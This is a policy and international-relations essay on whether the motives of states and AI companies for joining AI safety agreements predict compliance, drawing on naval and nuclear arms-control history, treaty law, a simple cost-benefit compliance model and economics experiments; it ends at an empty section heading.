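# Why parties join AI safety agreements, and whether their motives predict compliance

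## Three reasons to sign, and how to tell them apart

The United States and Japan gained different things by signing the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of battle fleets. The United States secured a ten-to-six lead over Japan in battleship tonnage, and in return promised not to fortify bases in the western Pacific. That promise gave Japan a substantial advantage in Northeast Asia, as John Maurer observes in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018).

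Governments and companies now make artificial intelligence (AI) safety agreements, which commit members to limit, test or disclose some part of how they build or use AI systems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes the example of a rule requiring tests of how far a new model helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction, before anyone deploys it on a large scale. Such rules fall mainly on frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Like the naval powers, these companies and their governments may join the same agreement for different reasons. If those reasons are established in advance, do they predict who will comply, cheat, leave or accept inspection? The answer would help a negotiator decide how much checking to ask for, and from whom.

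### The three motives

A party has a stability motive when it joins because mutual restraint makes the competition less dangerous for that party. Baker and colleagues cite the history of arms control as evidence that extreme, shared risks can bring even rival powers to cooperate. The restraint has to be mutual because a state that holds back alone may fall behind. For some risks, it would also gain little safety, since a carelessly built system in another country could still cause damage everywhere.

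A party has a rival-constraint motive when it expects the agreement to limit a competitor more than itself. Maurer notes that a state can seek stricter limits on its adversary or propose equal limits on a technology that suits the adversary better. Similarly, a company that already runs an expensive testing programme might favour a rule requiring everyone to run one. Maurer suggests that the rival may still agree because it misjudges the deal or gains a different advantage from it, as Japan did. The two sides may also disagree about whom the deal will favour in the long run, or a politically weak leader may accept poor terms to win approval at home.

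That last case already involves a reputation motive, which means joining to win the approval of voters, customers, investors, regulators or other states. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the need to build public confidence in AI when a White House accord on the technology was signed in September 2026. That comes close to stating a reputation motive. A party with this motive needs its audience to notice that it signed, but does not strictly need the agreement to work.

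Maurer's typology also has three purposes, disarmament, stability and advantage, which only partly overlap with the three motives. He derives each from a theory of why wars start. People who blame certain weapons, especially those that reward striking first, want stability, which means limiting offensive arms while leaving states free to build defensive ones. People who blame certain states want advantage, so that peaceful powers stay ahead of aggressive ones. People who blame influence groups, above all the military-industrial complex, want disarmament, and they value a treaty at least as much for weakening those groups as for removing weapons.

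Maurer's idea of stability is narrower than the stability motive because he ties it to the balance between offence and defence, whereas an AI developer might simply want time to test its models without losing ground. What he calls advantage corresponds to the rival-constraint motive, but in his account the justification for seeking it is that the disadvantaged state is dangerous. A company can want to slow a competitor without believing that the competitor is dangerous.

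Disarmament has no direct counterpart among the motives. Maurer finds that it has influenced great powers especially through its public appeal, although Reagan and Gorbachev did have the long-term aim of eliminating nuclear weapons. A government that signs to satisfy a protest movement is acting for its reputation, whatever the protesters want. Reputation is missing from Maurer's list because he is sorting theories of how a treaty prevents war, and a party can sign for approval without holding any such theory.

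### Who the party is

A party such as the United States or Google is often a coalition whose members disagree about why they are signing, so attributing a single motive to it is a simplification. Political scientists describe a two-level game, in which a leader has to strike one bargain abroad and another at home. Maurer argues that leaders normally secure the domestic bargain through a compromise among different purposes, as when American officials with opposed aims all came to accept the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

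Maurer argues that such compromises are possible because the factions have different time horizons. Advocates of stability want concrete restrictions now and regard them as permanent, while advocates of advantage see a treaty as a temporary tool that they can discard once the competition has shifted in their favour. So the same text can give each group what it wants, at different times. Maurer concludes that the agreements likely to last longest are those that keep serving several agendas as conditions change. A party's motive at signing may therefore be a poor guide to its later conduct, because another faction may be in charge by then. The same presumably holds for a company whose founders, investors and safety staff all supported a pledge for different reasons.

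### From signature to withdrawal

States usually join a treaty in two steps. They first sign it, which authenticates the text and shows that they are willing to continue, and then ratify it, which means they accept it as binding. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that the interval gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. A state that never signed can often accede instead, with the same legal effect as ratification. Under Article 18 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a state that has signed but not ratified must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. Strictly, a party is a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty that is in force for it. A looser sense, which suits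 AI better, also includes companies that have signed a pledge.

Compliance is conduct that meets the terms of an agreement, whether or not the agreement caused it. How much a party's compliance reveals about its motives depends on the agreement's depth, meaning how far the agreement requires the party to change what it would otherwise have done. A company that promises to keep publishing the safety reports it already publishes will very likely comply, but its compliance won't show why it signed.

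A party breaches an agreement when it fails to meet the terms while still a member. The Vienna Convention defines a "material breach" as a repudiation that the Convention does not permit, or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If one side of a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. In a treaty with more parties, any other party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. A breach of a treaty that limits an arms race could plausibly meet that condition.

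Unlike a party that violates an agreement, a party that withdraws leaves openly and under the agreement's terms. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, and the departing state must give at least twelve months' notice. A government that withdraws properly has broken no promise, so counting withdrawals and violations together mixes two decisions that may have different causes. An agreement may also have an adjustment clause, which lets a party loosen its own commitment, for example if a rival does not follow suit, and still remain a member in good standing.

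None of this law governs a company's pledge, because the Vienna Convention applies only to treaties between states. An agreement's title also does not settle whether it is binding. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, states often choose the word "declaration" to indicate that they intend no legal obligation. President Trump called the White House accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026), and companies that sign such a document have nothing to ratify.

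Verification is how others check compliance, using tools such as satellites, written reports, inspectors and audits. In the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Verification in all its aspects* (2008), a panel of government experts defined it as collecting, collating and analysing information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. The panel wanted verification to deter cheating, catch violations early enough to deny the violator any benefit, and build confidence among those who comply. For AI, Baker and colleagues say inspectors would have to confirm both that developers are using their declared computing clusters as they claim and that nobody is running large undeclared ones.

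According to the panel's report, states that take part in verification reluctantly, or not at all, may attract suspicion. But the panel accepted that states have legitimate security and commercial secrets to protect, so reluctance is not proof of cheating. Non-compliance can also be inadvertent, in which case it doesn't show why the state joined. A government may misread its obligations, or lack the officials and laws to carry them out, as the panel found among states trying to implement a 2004 Security Council resolution against the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

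### Stated and inferred motives

A stated motive is the reason a party gives, in public or in private records. An inferred motive is the reason an observer attributes to the party from its position, interests or conduct. Observers have to infer motives because they can't directly perceive what someone else is thinking. *Why did they do that?* (O'Mahoney, 2015) calls this the fundamental problem of reason attribution and gives the example of a leader who signs a cease-fire. She may see it as a first step towards peace, or she might want to rest and redeploy her troops before attacking again, and her signature looks the same either way. The motives behind the Washington Naval Treaty are similarly ambiguous. Maurer cites it both as an attempt to make the Pacific safer for defenders and as a case of states seeking advantage.

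Private records may not reveal motives more reliably than public statements. O'Mahoney argues that private settings do not systematically favour the truth, and officials writing memoranda also have readers to persuade. Public statements can be useful even when they are insincere. A speaker who offers a justification must expect it to convince somebody, so a speech can be decent evidence about the audience even where it is weak evidence about the speaker. Sincere explanations can also be wrong, since psychologists have found people inventing reasons for their own behaviour, sometimes for things they had not done.

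Motives also overlap. A government might join an AI agreement because it fears an accident, hopes to slow a rival and faces worried voters, and it might have stayed out if any one of these had been missing. O'Mahoney suggests treating such motives as a single complex of reasons. That is a sensible way to explain why a party signed, but it is less useful for forecasting what the party will do once the voters stop worrying and the other two reasons remain. He also analyses only individual people, so divided parties pose a further problem that he doesn't address.

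### The circularity trap

To test whether motives predict compliance, we have to identify a party's motive from something other than whether it complied. Japan, for example, cheated on its interwar naval commitments. If we infer from the cheating that Japan signed to gain an advantage, we can't then use Japan as evidence that states which sign for advantage tend to cheat, because the way we identified the motive guaranteed that result.

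O'Mahoney's general rule is that a scholar who assumes a reason to make sense of an action cannot then use the action as evidence for that reason. His example is the political scientist John Ikenberry's account of why the United States built international organisations that limited its own freedom of action, which is that it wanted to convince other states that its intentions were benign. If a scholar only assumes this motive, the explanation does not rest on evidence, so contrary evidence cannot count against it. It would make no difference if the Americans involved had said they wanted control over some area of international activity, or wanted to placate a group of voters.

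Assumptions about motives can prove badly wrong when someone checks them. For years, scholars of international crises relied on the idea that leaders make threats credible by exposing themselves to punishment at home if they back down, because it was plausible and solved several puzzles. O'Mahoney reports that the historian Marc Trachtenberg then examined whether leaders had reasoned this way and found that, in the cases he studied, they had not.

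One reply, which economists associate with Milton Friedman, is that a party's real motive is irrelevant if treating the party "as if" it had some motive yields correct predictions. O'Mahoney objects that this abandons explanation for prediction. A negotiator might be happy with prediction alone, but would still have to assign the motive before the event for it to count as a prediction.

A claim that motive predicted conduct should therefore meet two conditions. The first is that the motive was documented before the conduct. Minutes of a meeting held before signing can qualify, but a memoir cannot, because its author knows what the party went on to do. An inferred motive can also qualify if the observer drew it from facts already visible at the time, such as how far a company trailed its competitors when it signed.

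The second condition is that another motive must not lead to the same prediction. Maurer writes that all the signatories of the interwar naval agreements pursued advantage within the agreed limits, but only the Germans and the Japanese cheated. If he is right, the wish for advantage does not by itself distinguish the cheats from the rest, however well the archives document it. Compliance under easy conditions does not distinguish the motives either, because a party with any of the three has reason to comply when inspectors are present, newspapers are covering the agreement and the rival is complying. The motives lead to different behaviour only when one of those conditions changes, for instance when the newspapers stop covering the agreement but the rival still complies.

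### What each kind of evidence can observe

Few kinds of evidence show motive and conduct equally well. Statistical comparisons also suffer from selection effects, where members behave differently from non-members because of who chose to join rather than because joining changed them.

| Kind of evidence | Motive | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Theorists assume it | Theorists deduce it and observe nothing |
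| Experiments | Researchers assign it or measure it in advance | Fully visible, but in an artificial setting |
| Treaty statistics | Seldom visible except through indirect indicators | Visible across many states |
| Archives of the US–Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) | Visible in private papers that predate the decisions | Visible, for very few parties |
| Records of chemical weapons treaties | Mostly inferred from a state's position when it joined | Visible where declarations and inspections reach |
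| Negotiations over inspection | Inferred, since secrecy and guilt can look alike | Accepting or refusing inspection is itself conduct |
| Older industry pledges | Mostly inferred | Visible where someone measured the results, such as emissions |
| Audits and scores of AI companies | Not visible | Visible as far as companies disclose it |
| AI companies' statements and internal rules | Stated motives only | Shows what a company permits itself, which it may or may not do |
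| US and Chinese official statements and actions | Stated motives, nearly all public | Partly visible, since much of it is secret |

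## Theory: what each motive should predict

No police force can arrest a state that breaks a treaty. Most scholars of international relations therefore think a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that it lasts as long as each member gains more from keeping it than from abandoning it (Simmons 2010, *Treaty Compliance and Violation*). The members punish a violator themselves, mainly by ending their own cooperation and trusting it less in future. A voluntary pledge among companies is in much the same position if no regulator enforces it. In both cases, we can use simple arithmetic to work out how a party with each of the three motives should behave.

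### The compliance condition

Suppose a party has signed an agreement and is deciding whether to break one of its terms in secret. Cheating would bring it a gain, g, such as a few months' lead over a competitor. There is some chance, p, that others will detect the cheating, and the party would then suffer a loss, L. The expected cost of cheating is p × L, so a party that weighs costs against benefits will comply when

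p × L > g

Dividing both sides by L gives p > g / L. The party's threshold is g / L, the chance of detection above which it complies. If g is larger than L, the threshold is above 1 and no amount of inspection will make the party comply, because cheating would leave it better off even if detection were certain.

Both g and L measure what the party itself cares about. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) make the same point about punishment in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* Punishment must hurt the violator at least as much as the violation benefited it. It need not match the harm to the victim, and responding with an equal violation may be too weak. The chance of detection depends partly on how an agreement gathers information. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes that treaties differ enormously in this, and that the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty provides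 for both routine and special inspections.

For a party with a stability motive, g should be small. Secretly pushing ahead would give it some advantage, but it joined because it thinks the race is dangerous, and its own cheating would add to the danger. L should be large, since discovery would probably end the mutual restraint it wanted.

A party that joins to constrain a rival gains more from cheating, because it advances while the rival keeps to the limits. It can also lose a lot if the rival discovers the cheating and stops observing the limits, but how much it loses depends on how far they still hold the rival back. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010), a comparison of two historical arms races, describes American proposals in the 1950s and 1960s for both superpowers to scrap ageing bombers. The United States had more long-range bombers and would have destroyed more, but the deal would still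 have increased its relative advantage. Once both sides relied on missiles, Soviet restraint in bombers would presumably have been worth much less to the United States.

For a party with a reputation motive, g is mostly the money and time that compliance takes, L is the approval it would lose, and p is the chance that its audience finds out. A confidential inspection report might lead a rival to abandon its restraint without the violator losing any public approval. If the audience includes a regulator, L also covers how the regulator will treat the company in future. In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, cooperation between firms and regulators depends partly on firms caring enough about future encounters to give up the short-term gains from evasion.

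### A worked example

The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Motive | Gain from cheating (g) | Loss if caught (L) | Threshold (g / L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Rival constraint, at signing | 6 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Rival constraint, after the rival's restraint loses value | 6 | 5 | 1.2 (impossible to reach) |
| Reputation | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |

The stability-seeker complies once the chance of detection exceeds 0.2, so fairly light inspection is enough. The rival-constrainer complies only if that chance exceeds 0.6. If the rival then falls behind for unrelated reasons, its restraint is worth less and L drops to 5. The party would then cheat even if detection were certain, because it would gain 6 and lose only 5.

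The reputation-seeker also has a threshold of 0.6, but its audience can detect breaches of some terms more easily than others. Suppose the agreement requires companies to publish a safety report and to limit their internal use of untested models. The audience would notice a missing report with probability 0.9, so the expected loss is 4.5, more than the gain of 3. It would learn of forbidden internal use with probability only 0.2, so the expected loss is 1. The company therefore publishes the report and ignores the limit.

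Now suppose all three parties belong to the same agreement and the chance of detecting a violation is 0.5 on every term. The stability-seeker would comply and the other two would cheat. This is unlikely to last, because most of what the stability-seeker stands to lose is the others' restraint. If it learns that they are cheating, its L might fall from 10 to 1, and then it has no reason to comply either. So for the whole agreement to hold, the chance of detection must be above 0.6, the highest threshold among its members, even though the stability-seeker would have complied at 0.2.

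Inspection on that scale may expose more military or commercial secrets than some parties will tolerate. The negotiator could instead ask for less, which reduces g, or arrange heavier penalties, which increase L. Downs and colleagues raise another possibility, which is to admit only states that will seldom need to break the rules. The remaining members might be able to set and enforce stricter terms, which could make up for the loss of the others.

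### Cheating or leaving

A party that no longer wants to comply can also withdraw openly. It then makes the same gain, g, and certainly loses the benefits of membership, but it avoids the extra penalty for breaking its word. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, illustrate that penalty with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. They argue that if the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system without a treaty in place, the United States would have responded in a limited way, perhaps by building its own, whereas the same system built in violation of the treaty would have provoked hostility in all areas and endangered cooperation for a long time.

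The rival-constrainer's original L of 10 might therefore consist of 8 for the rival's restraint and 2 for the penalty. Withdrawal would then lose the party 8 and gain it only 6, so it stays. If the value of the rival's restraint falls from 8 to 3, withdrawal leaves the party 3 better off than complying. Whether cheating would be even better depends on how likely inspectors are to detect it. If p is 0.8, cheating has an expected loss of 4 and a net gain of 2, so the party should withdraw. If p is 0.4, the expected loss is 2 and the net gain is 4, so it should stay and cheat. Better inspection cannot make this party comply, but it can lead the party to withdraw openly instead of cheating, so that the other members at least know it is not complying.

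A stability-seeker should withdraw when it discovers that its rival is cheating. Withdrawal would lose it little of the rival's restraint, whereas cheating secretly in return would still carry a penalty. If the agreement has an adjustment clause, the stability-seeker can use that instead of withdrawing. A reputation-seeker should prefer to remain a member and neglect the hidden terms, because its audience will probably notice a withdrawal. The exception is when the audience turns against the agreement itself.

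| Motive | When the party should cheat | When it should withdraw openly | Change most likely to alter its conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Seldom, and mainly where inspection is very weak | When the rival is cheating, or the race no longer seems dangerous | Evidence about the rival's compliance |
| Rival constraint | When inspection is weak and the rival's restraint still has value | When the rival's restraint has lost value and inspection is strong | A shift in relative strength, or a new technology that the limits do not cover |
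| Reputation | On terms that its audience cannot see | When its audience comes to dislike the agreement | A change in the audience's attention or opinion |

If a different faction takes control of a party, the row that applies to it may change as well.

There is some evidence that changes like these lead to violations. Simmons cites research by Ashley Leeds and Burcu Savun, which found that over the past two centuries, states were more than twice as likely to violate a military alliance treaty after a significant change in a member's relative power or domestic political institutions, or after the formation of a new outside alliance. However, this doesn't confirm the table's prediction that parties with different motives respond to different changes.

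### Accidental breaches and shallow agreements

The compliance condition assumes that a breach is a choice, but Chayes and Chayes argue that deliberate violations are rare. Governments have limited time for analysis, so they usually follow an established rule instead of repeatedly recalculating its costs and benefits. They also helped to write the treaty, so it should partly reflect their interests, and their officials generally feel obliged to obey the law. An official who proposes an outright violation therefore has to do a lot of persuading. Chayes and Chayes cite a survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply.

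Chayes and Chayes attribute most apparent breaches to ambiguous language, a lack of capacity, or the time that social and economic changes take. The ABM Treaty, for example, required certain radars to be on the periphery of a country's territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, which was arguably allowed, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought this contributed to the Soviet decision to build another at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Chayes and Chayes regard Krasnoyarsk as the exception among the violations that the United States alleged each year, because the others were open to dispute.

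Capacity matters most when a government has promised to change what other people do. A treaty on sulphur dioxide binds states, but the pollution comes from power stations and cars, so each state has to pass laws, write regulations and enforce them. A government that joined an AI agreement would have a similar task with its developers.

Downs and colleagues call this the managerial school, because it treats non-compliance as a problem to manage through clearer rules, technical help and greater transparency, with little need for punishment. They accept that compliance is generally high, but object that states choose which treaties to write and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect members to violate continually.

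They compare this to a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music funding did harm. She attends concerts in her own district and in one that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds equally few in both. She concludes that rehearsals make no difference, but the orchestras that lost rehearsal time may have switched to easier pieces. A compliance rate is similarly hard to interpret without knowing how deep the treaty was.

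Downs and colleagues use a model of two states that start with tariffs of 100 percent to show why deeper agreements need more enforcement. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat increases faster than the benefit of the treaty. If both sides cut tariffs by 5 percent, the threat of suspending the deal for two periods is enough to deter cheating. Longer punishments can sustain larger cuts, but even if any violation would end cooperation forever, the largest sustainable cut is about 37 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including how much the states value the future.

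Many well-known treaties were shallow by this standard. The interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. It also allowed both sides more submarine-launched missiles. Most of the cuts in the chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer came before states ratified it. For these treaties, g in the compliance condition was close to zero, so parties would have complied whatever their motive.

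The Washington Naval Treaty required more of its members, and they broke it more often. It allowed them to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American carriers were closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian one each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent. Maurer attributes the interwar cheating to Germany and Japan alone. The American and Italian violations make it harder to link cheating to any one motive, although Japan's were more systematic. Ambiguity explains some of the disputes over Pacific fortifications, since the treaty did not define "naval base", but Downs and colleagues find it an implausible explanation for the oversized ships.

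A treaty on oil pollution offers some support to both schools. From 1954 to 1978, it limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, where few people could see them, and discharges ran at several times the legal limit. In 1978 governments began to require separate ballast tanks instead. These were expensive but easy to check, and compliance became almost perfect. The managerial school credits greater transparency. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. In the compliance condition p multiplies L, so the new rule probably worked because it increased both.

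Supporters of the managerial view have a good argument that transparency can be useful even without punishment, because discovery may destroy the gain from cheating. A surprise attack, for example, is worth much less if the victim knows about it in advance. A party then does better by complying when p × L > (1 − p) × g, which is easier to meet than the original condition. The rival-constrainer with g = 6 and L = 5 would comply once p passed about 0.55, whereas under the original one it would never comply. Whether this applies to AI depends on the violation. A company that has secretly trained a stronger model will still have the model after inspectors find it, unless the agreement provides some way to take it out of use.

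Downs and colleagues also concede that a few arms treaties look deep despite having no enforcement provisions. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cut the warheads it covered by about 40 percent. They suggest this cut may have been shallower than it appears, because the Soviet political system was collapsing. That is plausible, but nobody can observe what a surviving Soviet Union would have built, and any estimate of depth has the same weakness.

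### Sincere and strategic members

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2009) distinguishes between sincere and strategic ratifiers of human rights treaties. Sincere ratifiers value a treaty's content and expect to comply. Strategic ratifiers join to win praise, avoid criticism or obtain benefits such as better access to trade, without fully expecting to comply. She also identifies "false negatives", governments that support a treaty's aims but don't ratify it, often because of political or legal obstacles at home. The United States, for instance, has fairly strong legal protections for women but has not ratified the UN convention on discrimination against them. A party's refusal to join an agreement is therefore weak evidence that it opposes the agreement's aims.

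Simmons argues that strategic ratification makes most sense when outsiders have little information, which keeps p low, or when leaders care mainly about the near future, which makes a later loss seem small. Leaders can also misjudge the risk. Augusto Pinochet's government in Chile ratified the convention against torture in 1988, and about ten years later the convention served as a basis for detaining him. One of his advisers said this possibility had never occurred to them.

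She doubts that most governments ratify for show. If ratifying brought praise with no drawbacks, they should all have rushed to do it, but the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights took ten years to collect the 35 ratifications it needed to enter into force. Governments that ratify without intending to comply also give their critics a standard to hold them to.

Parties that join for reputation resemble strategic ratifiers, while those that join for stability are usually sincere. Parties that join to constrain a rival don't fit well in either group. They sincerely want the agreement to constrain at least the other side, and may intend to comply themselves as long as the bargain favours them.

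A burdensome term can separate sincere parties from strategic ones if only the sincere think membership is worth the burden. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that membership is worth 8 to a sincere party and 3 to a strategic one. With an entry burden of 5, only the sincere party would join. Both would join if the burden were 2, and neither would if it were 9. Simmons's 2010 review distinguishes burdens that parties bear before joining, which screen out the uncommitted, from those that follow a violation, which give members a reason to comply.

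*International institutions* (Martin, 2017) argues that institutions can impose only limited costs on members who break their commitments, but can also impose costs as a condition of membership, which makes joining a signal. Martin had earlier applied the idea to American presidents in *The President and International Commitments* (2003). Presidents can often avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement. A formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, which makes it slower and harder, and she argues that presidents sometimes choose one to show other countries that they intend to comply. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek) tested several kinds of costly signal in experiments and found that each could make a promise more credible when the cost was high.

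An entry cost will not necessarily keep out a rival-constrainer. The one in the earlier example valued its rival's restraint at 8, so it would pay 5 as readily as the sincere party. A rich company might also pay because it can afford to. To discourage parties that plan to cheat, a term has to burden them more than it burdens the others. Early inspection of computing clusters might do this, since it would ruin a plan for a secret training run, while an honest developer would lose only some privacy. There is some evidence that states pay attention to such terms. *Sovereignty Relinquished*, a study of which states joined the international human rights covenants, finds that surveillance and enforcement provisions affected their decisions more than the content of the treaties did. Establishing whether such terms select the parties that will comply requires statistical work on members and non-members.

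### Are motives necessary?

Simmons observes that signalling models predict which parties will comply but do not explain why some are more committed than others. A party's motive might explain this, but a sceptic could reply that its interests and power are enough to explain it. Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist quoted by Chayes and Chayes, wrote that states "will keep their bargains as long as it is in their interest". On this view, an analyst could estimate g and L from military strength or market share, and p from the quality of inspection, without asking why the party joined.

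This works well as long as nothing changes, but parties with the same threshold can respond differently to the same event. In the worked example, the rival-constrainer and the reputation-seeker both had a threshold of 0.6, but only the rival-constrainer would have less reason to comply if the rival grew weaker, and only the reputation-seeker would if the public lost interest. Measuring their interests again after the event would not be a prediction. Chayes and Chayes similarly argue that nobody can test, without circular reasoning, the realist claim that states comply only when it suits them.

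*To Arms Control or Not* provides some historical evidence that the pursuit of power does not fully explain why rivals negotiate arms limits. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear arms for decades, whereas Britain and France never negotiated limits during their nineteenth-century naval race. The study assumes that all four sought an advantage over their rival. It attributes the difference to how closely the superpowers' arms race was tied to the rest of their diplomacy, not to how the rivals compared their forces or how good their intelligence was. Because rivals with the same aim behaved so differently, the comparison counts against the view that motives alone predict conduct. However, the study covers only two cases, and it concerns whether rivals negotiate, not whether they comply.

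The sceptic's case is strongest when an observer has inferred the motive from the party's position. If the only evidence that a company wants to slow its rivals is that it trails them, then the motive adds nothing to a forecast based on its market position. To show that motives matter, researchers would need to find parties in similar positions with different documented reasons for joining, and see whether they reacted differently to the same change.

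## Experiments: motives assigned or measured in advance

Experimenters can compare parties who are in the same position but have different reasons to comply, which historians can seldom do. They can randomly assign people to situations that appeal to different motives, or record what each person wants before a rule takes effect, and then observe who complies.

### Effort that others can see

A party with a reputation motive should do more when its audience is watching. An experiment tested this by giving 161 Princeton undergraduates a deliberately dull task. The students alternately pressed two keys for up to five minutes, and each pair of presses earned a donation for a charity, starting at one cent and falling. The experimenters randomly chose some students to tell the others in the room afterwards how much they had donated, and kept everyone else's effort anonymous.

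Students completed an average of 822 pairs in public and 548 in private when they thought their peers approved of the charity. When they thought their peers disliked it, they made little effort in either setting, and publicity made no significant difference. This counts against the idea that the students were just showing off how fast they could type.

Some participants also earned money for themselves, at the same rate as the donation. For the approved charities, this raised effort in private from 548 pairs to 740 but had no significant effect in public. The experimenters argue that onlookers can't tell whether a paid volunteer is generous, so payment reduces the approval the volunteer gets. By the same reasoning, a company that receives government contracts for signing a safety pledge might get less public credit for signing.

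A field version, in which 151 people at a university gym cycled for charity, had less clear results. Payment again increased effort only in private, but publicity by itself had no statistically significant effect. People who cared most about their image may have avoided the event because they could be assigned an unpopular charity.

The laboratory result fits the prediction that a party seeking a good reputation will neglect terms its audience can't see. However, the experimenters varied the audience without measuring how much each student cared about approval, so they couldn't have predicted which students would do less in private.

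Publicity may also improve promises more than conduct. In a laboratory game modelled on the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty under which each country sets its own target, players agreed on a group target, announced individual pledges and then decided how much to contribute. A review process was more likely to affect targets and pledges than contributions, and any increase in contributions was fairly small. *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* reports a similarly discouraging result from another economic game.

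### Promises without an audience

Some people keep promises even when nobody could identify them if they broke them. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, ran an experiment in which 192 students in Jena, Germany, exchanged short messages in pairs. The computer then picked one student from each pair, who could either keep 14 euros and leave the other with nothing, or take 10 euros and give the other a five-in-six chance of 12 euros. Most students had promised beforehand to choose the generous option.

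After the messages, the computer gave half of the deciders a new partner. The deciders knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier conversation, but the recipients did not know whether they had been switched. A recipient who had received a promise from someone else therefore expected as much generosity as one still with the original partner.

Students who had made a promise chose the generous option 73 percent of the time when they stayed with the person they had promised, and 54 percent of the time when they were switched to a stranger who had received the same promise from somebody else. The students' estimates of what their partners expected did not differ significantly between the two situations, so a wish to avoid disappointing people can't explain the gap. The gap also can't be due to more honest people making more promises, because the computer decided who was switched.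 Vanberg concludes that people prefer to keep their own word.

This preference is separate from the stability, rival-constraint and reputation motives, and a party with any of them might have it. In the compliance condition, it adds a cost, k, that a party bears for breaking its word even if nobody finds out. The party then complies when

p × L + k > g

In Jena, g was four euros, so a modest k could change the decision. The same k would matter much less to a company whose g was a six-month lead in AI development, unless k grew with the stakes.

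The switched students also resemble a new president or chief executive who inherits a commitment from a predecessor. The other parties still expect compliance, but the new leader never promised it. If the analogy holds, an agreement that relies on its signatories' sense of honour will weaken when they leave office.

### Rules that a group chose for itself

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, came closer to measuring a motive in advance by recording, before a rule took effect, whether each person wanted it. They divided 276 Brown University students into groups of four, whose members played a prisoner's dilemma against one another. If both players cooperated, each earned 50 points, and if both defected, each earned 40. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator earned 10.

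After ten rounds, each group voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator. The fine cut the defector's 60 points to 48, which made cooperating the better response to a cooperator. But defecting was still much better against a defector, so a player had to be about 94 percent sure that the other would cooperate before cooperating was worth the risk. Only 53 percent of students voted for the fine.

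The computer then decided at random whether to count a group's votes. If it ignored them, it randomly either imposed the fine or left the game unchanged. So some students who wanted the fine got it because their group chose it, and others because the computer did. Cooperation in the next round was as follows.

| Situation | Voted for the fine | Voted against the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Group chose the fine | 82% | 41% |
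| Computer imposed the fine | 58% | 42% |
| Group rejected the fine | 24% | 15% |
| Computer left the game unchanged | 24% | 4% |

Groups that chose the fine cooperated 72 percent of the time, and groups that rejected it 17.5 percent, a gap of about 55 percentage points. Part of the gap is a selection effect, because the groups that chose the fine contained more supporters, who cooperated somewhat more even without it. Dal Bó and colleagues estimated that the groups that rejected the fine would have cooperated only 4 points more if they had contained as many supporters as the groups that chose it. They used the groups with an imposed outcome to estimate that the fine raises cooperation by 36 points when nobody has chosen it. The remaining 14 points are the effect of having chosen the rule.

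Those 14 points may arise because players infer from a successful vote that their partners probably support the rule. In ten further sessions with 148 other students, the experimenters told players whether at least two or at most two members of the group had voted for the fine. Among supporters who knew that at least two had, cooperation under an imposed fine was still only 62.5 percent, compared with 82 percent in groups that had chosen the fine.

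A student's vote also predicted conduct fairly well. In the further sessions, the computer imposed the fine on most groups. In those groups, 63 percent of students who had voted for the fine cooperated in the next round, compared with 28 percent of those who had voted against it. The gap was smaller in the original sessions, at 58 to 42 percent, and with only about thirty students on each side it could have been due to chance. Still, supporters and opponents behaved differently under identical payoffs, which is the kind of evidence the sceptic of motives asks for.

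A vote is an imperfect measure of motive, though. Students with higher maths scores were more likely to support the fine, and anyone who expected partners to defect regardless had little reason to vote for it. A student could even support it hoping to defect while the others cooperated, which is similar to joining an agreement to constrain a rival. Ten of the 55 supporters in groups that chose the fine defected in the next round. They may have planned to all along or may have distrusted their partners, and we can't tell which from the votes.

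In *The Democracy Effect*, Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei used a different method to confirm the effect of choosing a rule in the 2010 data. But they found no such effect in a new experiment where each person's earnings did not depend on anyone else's effort. Choosing a rule may therefore help mainly when people need confidence that others will follow it, as a party with a stability motive does.

### Voters as the audience

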